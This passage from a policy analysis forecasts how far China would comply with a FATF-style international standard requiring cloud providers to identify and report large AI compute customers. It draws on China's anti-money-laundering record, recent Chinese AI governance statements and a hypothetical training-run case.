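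The decision to list a country is also political, because the FATF makes it by consensus. When members discussed listing Pakistan in February 2018, China reportedly objected at first but then relented, leaving Turkey as the only opponent. Pakistan was listed that June, so one objection was evidently not enough to prevent it. China would have more supporters than Pakistan had, and many governments would worry about how listing China would affect their trade.

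FATF members suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to blacklist Russia, but Russia was still not on the blacklist in October 2026. If members could not agree to blacklist Russia, they would probably find it very hard to list China over its rules on company ownership.

Listing might not work as well on China either. Morse's mechanism depends on a country needing foreign banks more than they need it. Chinese banks get most of their money from domestic deposits, and foreign companies would still want to trade with China. Chinese banks' overseas branches would probably face more questions and higher costs. Beijing would dislike that, but Latvia faced a much greater threat.

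The United States has even less reason to fear grey-listing. Before its evaluation, the Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked whether the FATF would ever grey-list it. The evaluation rated only two outcomes low and gave ten failing technical ratings, well short of the old grey-listing thresholds for overall performance. The FATF put the country in enhanced follow-up, as it had China in 2019, and recommended, among other actions, ending the exemption for American owners that FinCEN made permanent in August.

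## What the record predicts for a compute customer standard

Under a compute customer standard, Chinese cloud companies would have to ask large customers many of the questions that Chinese banks already ask, so China's FATF record is a reasonable place to start a forecast. But most of the differences between renting chips and holding a bank account make China look more likely to apply the rule at home, and less likely to share the results, than its FATF record alone suggests.

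### How renting chips differs from banking

China adopted the FATF's rules partly because they helped it enforce its currency controls and pursue corrupt officials abroad. It would also have domestic reasons to want a list of large compute customers, such as directing scarce chips to favored projects. But it would have reason to resist sharing that list with other governments. A report on a suspicious bank transfer gives a foreign government information about one suspect, while a year of compute reports could show which Chinese laboratories were training large models, how large the models were and who was paying. The United States could use the names for its export blacklist. This is probably the most important difference between the two fields, and it makes Chinese cooperation less likely on every duty that involves another government.

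Chinese cloud companies already collect some of the information a compute customer standard would require. Since 2017, the Cybersecurity Law has required companies that provide internet access, phone lines and similar services to check their users' real identities. The big cloud companies ask for an identity card or a business license before they rent out servers on the mainland. For a corporate customer, that usually gives them the names of the company and its legal representative. The retired schoolteacher in the earlier example has a genuine identity card and would pass this check. Real-name registration therefore makes it much easier to identify named customers but does little to show who controls them.

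A compute regulator would also have fewer companies to watch. The PBC assesses some 5,000 financial institutions, while a handful of companies, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and the state-owned telecom carriers, provide most of China's large-scale cloud computing. The pattern is similar worldwide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international rules for the most advanced AI can focus on five to ten of the biggest companies. This raises the forecast for supervision, though not in proportion to the difference in numbers, because smaller Chinese companies and local governments also rent out chips, and a customer who wanted to avoid questions would probably go to them.

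A bigger problem is that some of the largest training runs have no outside customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that this limits the comparison with finance, where regulators can rely on banks as intermediaries. An AI company that owns its chips doesn't need an intermediary. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all sell cloud computing and develop their own models, so they could train a model in their own data centers without creating a customer record. Google could do the same in the United States. China could comply fully with a customer standard and still reveal little about its leading developers, unless the standard also required providers to report their own training runs.

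Governments could also punish China by cutting off its access to chips. That would be a more direct loss than being put on the FATF's grey list, which works mainly by making foreign banks wary and so matters less to a country whose banks rely on domestic deposits. IAI, an Italian foreign policy institute, points out that computing power can be detected, measured and physically withheld, and that its supply chain is highly concentrated. But the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, so it has already used much of this threat, and China has responded by building up its own chip industry. An offer to relax the restrictions would probably influence China more than a threat to tighten them. The United States would find that offer hard to make, because it restricts the chips to slow down Chinese military AI, and customer reports would not do that.

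State bodies would be major compute customers. The FATF's 2019 evaluation noted the dominant role of state-owned enterprises in China's economy, and universities, ministries and the armed forces also want AI. In some cases, a state regulator would have to check whether a state-owned provider had asked a state laboratory the right questions. Compliance is therefore likely to be weaker for state-linked customers, some of which China's banking rules already exempt from ownership checks.

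### Peer review or inspection

Researchers who want a FATF for AI disagree about which uses of AI it would suit. *Beyond Training* (2026), which studies how governments could monitor AI models already in use, considers anti-money-laundering rules a closer comparison than drug safety monitoring or aviation safety reporting, because AI use, like finance, involves huge numbers of small transactions spread across many companies. It also argues that the financial rules survive only because governments built the FATF, its mutual evaluations and the Egmont Group, without which people could move their money through places with weaker checks. The same reasoning applies to training runs, which a developer could move to a country that doesn't require compute providers to find out who is behind a customer.

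SCSP, an American think tank that works on technology competition, proposes a new AI body whose members would review each other's regulators, much as FATF members do. Members that broke the rules would face consequences in the market. Governments would have twice as many votes as companies and other non-state members, and each government's share would depend on how many qualifying private AI companies it had. If China joined, it could have one of the largest shares, which might make the body more attractive to Beijing but less so to the governments that most want China monitored.

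Others doubt that peer review is enough. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* notes that some observers want international inspectors to find and visit large data centers, partly on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also borrows from the IAEA. Under it, the United States and China would each run their own verification, using declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, while a central agency protected commercial secrets.

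China's FATF record gives the doubters some support, because the Chinese government supplied most of the figures in its own evaluation. Independent verification would reduce the reliance on government figures, but it would help much less with identifying customers. Satellites can photograph a data center and its power lines, but they can't show who is renting the chips. A foreign government would still need the provider's records to find that out, and it would usually need the Chinese government's permission to get them.

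### What China has said about reporting and verification

In their many statements on AI oversight in 2025 and 2026, Chinese officials and institutions were fairly open to reporting and verification in general, but they did not propose giving other governments the names of compute customers.

The most relevant domestic document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, published in September under the guidance of the internet regulator. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace and may develop faster than people can foresee or control. A government that believes this has a safety reason to know about the largest training runs. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes a researcher involved in the framework as saying it combines companies' own assessments with third-party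 checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same article, an official of the internet regulator admitted that regular professional testing still had gaps. The framework has sections on developing, deploying, running and using AI, but none on compute customers.

The World Internet Conference, an international body that China hosts, has gone further in two expert reports. The first, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2025), would require companies and research institutions to share information at key stages, including the allocation of computing resources. It also proposes regular reviews of whether countries keep their commitments, citing the IAEA and the World Trade Organization as models. Of these Chinese-hosted proposals, it comes closest to a compute standard. But it also criticizes export controls and rules written by "small cliques," and Beijing would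 probably apply that label to IAI's plan for the G7 countries to back an international body on compute standards.

The second report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), proposes three levels of verification. Outsiders would first review a company's commitments and records, then test how its models behave. Later they might use technical methods such as hardware attestation, in which a chip produces cryptographic evidence about itself or the software it is running. The report also suggests common fields for incident reports, contact points in each country and deadlines for responses. Such deadlines would have helped CAMLMAC's foreign partners.

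Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and China Telecom are among the contributors to the second report, so some of the companies that would have to apply a compute standard have at least discussed verification. However, the report leaves out military AI, sets no threshold for training compute, and says that its conclusions do not represent the position of any country. Both reports are best treated as a sign of what Chinese experts may propose in public, not as an offer from Beijing.

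The government's own statements are more general. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to exchange views on AI risks and set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Foreign minister Wang Yi said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson made such talks conditional on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

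The incident channel might become a precedent for unprompted warnings. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A warning about a malfunctioning model also reveals much less than a customer's name, and both countries have an interest in receiving such warnings.

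China is also recruiting members for an institution of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) presents it mainly as a way to help countries develop their AI capacity. The organization could one day host a reporting standard, and China would probably join that standard more readily than one written by the G7. The United States might then stay out, which would remove much of the standard's value.

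These statements make it slightly more likely that China would join a standard and accept some form of review, especially under the United Nations. They barely change the forecast for whether it would share names. When the FATF visited in 2018, China's laws already provided for more cooperation with foreign requests than China gave in practice, and general statements about cooperation are weaker evidence than laws.

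### The forecast, duty by duty

The forecasts in the table assume that China and the United States have both joined, and that members review each other periodically but do not threaten anything as severe as a trading ban. The percentages are judgments about the first five years of membership. Confidence refers to the quality of the evidence, so a very low probability can come with high confidence.

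| Duty | FATF evidence | Adjustment for compute | Forecast | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing the rule | First law passed just before admission; most other rules followed, some very late | Up, because real-name rules exist | 90% that a binding rule is in force within two years | High |
| Identifying named customers | Good rules, but banks still fined for poor checks in 2026 | Up, because there are few providers and large contracts | 85% that the biggest providers can name nearly all their large customers | High |
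| Finding beneficial owners | Low effectiveness in 2019; new register has a large exemption | Slightly up, because providers could investigate each large customer | 30% that the first review finds the checks largely effective | Medium |
| Covering state-linked customers | Party bodies and the military exempt from ownership checks | Down, because the work is more sensitive | 60% for ordinary state-owned companies; 5% for the military | Medium for companies; high for the military |
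| Supervision | Moderate effectiveness; mostly small fines | Up for the number of firms, down for a new regulator | 65% that the regulator inspects all the biggest providers and penalizes at least one | Medium |
| Accepting evaluators | Two full FATF evaluations | Down, because data centers are more sensitive than banks | 80% for a visit with interviews; 15% for free choice of data centers and customer files | Medium |
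| Answering requests | Information provided equal to 76% of requests; many thin replies | Down for secrecy, up if names are already in a national database | 60% that China answers most requests; 20% that most answers about companies name the real owner | Low |
| Volunteering information | FATF told China to send more without being asked | Down, because China gains little | 10% for regular warnings about Chinese customers | Medium |

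The first two forecasts are the safest. China could probably introduce the basic duty through a regulation under its existing cybersecurity laws, without waiting years for a new statute. Providers also have a commercial reason to know who owes them money for thousands of chips. The less convenient parts could come late. Ownership reporting took China 17 years under the FATF, so a government that wanted it early would have to make it a condition of entry.

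The forecast for ownership is as high as 30%, despite the FATF's "low" rating, because a cloud company might have only a few dozen customers near the threshold, while a bank can have millions of corporate accounts. The bank can't interview the people behind each account, but the cloud company could ask each customer for contracts, bank references and the name of whoever approved the spending. But Chinese banks have found ownership checks difficult even with years of guidance, and cloud companies would start with less experience and no access to the ownership register.

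State-owned companies are harder to predict. Beijing might be willing to report that a state-owned carmaker had rented chips to train driving software, since this is hardly a secret. It would be much less willing to report a defense manufacturer, and many Chinese companies do both civilian and military work. The 60% forecast covers companies with no obvious military business.

The forecast for supervision depends on which agency gets the job. The PBC left online lenders uninspected for years but later fined payment companies heavily. An agency that has inspected technology companies could start quickly, while a new one might spend most of the five years hiring staff and writing guidance.

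Accepting evaluators falls between domestic implementation and foreign sharing, because a visit lets outsiders see the system but does not necessarily give them any customer's name. China has accepted such visits before and prepared for them. According to the FATF, it published its first national risk assessment in June 2018, a month before the assessors arrived. China let American audit inspectors choose which firms and files to examine, but only under the threat of a trading ban. Without a comparable threat, a compute evaluator would more likely get meetings at data centers that China had approved.

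Answering requests is the hardest duty to forecast, because the best evidence is ten years old and comes from a less sensitive field. Encouragingly, the assessors found that China had never refused a request for legal assistance on grounds of confidentiality. But its secrecy about its terrorist-financing cases suggests that China might not answer a compute request that touches on national security, even if it never formally refuses.

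Partners may also want more than China usually gives. China received 392 requests for legal assistance through its foreign ministry from 2012 to 2016, and 306 of them were for investigating and collecting evidence. CAMLMAC often sent only what it already had on file. If compute providers had to report owners' names to a national database, the forecast chance of naming the real owner might rise from 20% to about 35%. It would not rise much further, because some names would be wrong and some customers would be too sensitive to discuss.

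China might volunteer information when doing so benefited it. If a criminal group were using rented chips in another country to attack Chinese banks, Beijing would have a strong reason to warn that country. It would be much more surprising if China regularly sent warnings about Chinese companies.

The evaluation due in 2027 should change some of these forecasts. A "substantial" rating for international cooperation would justify raising the forecast that China would answer most requests to about 70%, particularly if its partners reported fuller replies. A second "low" rating on ownership, with a register in operation, would cut the ownership forecast to perhaps 15%.

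### An illustration: a 90-day training run

In a hypothetical case, a trading company registered in Shenzhen belongs on paper to a retired schoolteacher. It rents chips from a cloud provider outside China for a 90-day training run, which uses computing power at a steady rate and would reach the reporting threshold on the last day. The regulator in the provider's country asks the Chinese authorities who controls the company.

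The table uses the delays the FATF recorded for financial requests, counting a month as 30 days. On day 45, the provider would receive the alert at 50% of the threshold that Egan and Heim suggested.

| Type of request | Recorded delay | Answer if sent on day 1 | Answer if sent on day 45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent intelligence request | 6 to 8 working days | Days 9 to 13 | Days 53 to 57 |
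| Ordinary intelligence request | About two months | Around day 61 | Around day 105 |
| Question about company ownership | Two to five months | Days 61 to 151 | Days 105 to 195 |
| Formal legal assistance | Up to five weeks for clearance alone | Work starts by day 36; answer later | Work starts by day 80; answer later |

If the regulator waited for the alert, it would not learn who owned the company until 15 to 105 days after the training had finished. Even if it asked on the first day, the answer might come two months too late.

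The urgent channel looks fast enough, but China would probably send only what was already on file, in this case the schoolteacher's name. Suppose that reply arrived on day 13 and the regulator immediately asked who was behind the schoolteacher. If China took as long to answer as it has for past ownership questions, the second reply would arrive between day 73 and day 163.

These dates are rough. The ownership delays come from only two cases, both older than China's ownership register. If the company had named its real owner in the register, a Chinese official could now find the name within minutes, and most of the wait would be for permission to send it. But this company could probably use the register's exemption, and a politically sensitive request could take longer than any of the financial requests.

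The foreign regulator would not have to wait for Beijing in this case, because the chips are in its own country. It could order the provider to suspend the customer until the company proved who controlled it. If the chips were in a Chinese data center, the regulator would have no such power. It would probably not have received the alert either, so it might never know to ask about the customer.

### Designing around the weak points

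The illustration suggests that a standard should require customers to prove who controls them before training starts. Providers would refuse to supply computing power above a certain level until they had this proof, and would then report the owner to their government. Honest companies would object to the delay, especially start-ups with complicated investor structures. A determined customer could still lie, as some bank customers do, but the provider would have documents to check before deciding whether to supply the computing power.

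Governments could then exchange compute reports automatically in a fixed format, as tax authorities do with bank account data, and Chinese officials would no longer decide case by case how much to send. The tax precedent is a limited guide, though, because China mostly sends data about people who live in the receiving country and gives up little by doing so. Foreign governments would want compute reports mainly about Chinese customers in China, which is a much bigger request.

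Negotiators could start with the easier half of the standard, in which each government reports customers from other member countries to those countries' authorities. China, for example, would tell France about French companies renting chips in Shanghai. This would catch companies that went abroad to avoid rules at home, and China would probably comply fairly well. It would miss Chinese laboratories using Chinese data centers, which are the main reason many governments would want the standard. Starting this way makes sense only if the agreement sets a date for extending reporting to domestic customers, since China tends to postpone optional duties.

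Reciprocity would help, because Chinese companies rent chips abroad and Beijing would receive reports about them. It might value those reports for the same reason it values data on its residents' foreign bank accounts. But some of these companies go abroad to use chips that American export controls keep out of China, and Beijing may not want their names recorded. Equal terms would also require the United States to tell China about some customers of American providers, and Congress might well refuse.

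State customers need a separate rule. One compromise would let governments withhold the names of military customers but require them to report how much computing power those customers used in total. Other members could then see whether the exemption was growing. But even a total would reveal something about military capability, so both China and the United States might reject it. A government could also label a civilian laboratory military to keep it out of the reports, so without some limit, the exemption could exclude many of the customers the standard is meant to cover.

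Evaluators should rate what providers and governments do, and should do so more often than every six years. Test purchases like those in the shell-company experiment would show whether providers ask who owns the customer, though China would probably insist that its own regulator run them. When one government asks another for information, both could record the date, the question and whether the reply named an owner. These records would show how often China answered each country, which no one can calculate from the FATF's figures. Publishing the results might discourage governments from complaining honestly about a partner they still needed, although a shared record of dates is harder to dispute than a complaint.

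Any reward should depend on continued sharing, as it does in the American audit agreement, where the PCAOB can reconsider its view of China every year. A compute standard could similarly tie access to foreign cloud services or some types of chip to an annual finding that a member was answering requests. The finding would have to concern the standard alone, because if Washington also used it to punish China over trade or Taiwan, Beijing would have no reason to think that answering requests would preserve its access.
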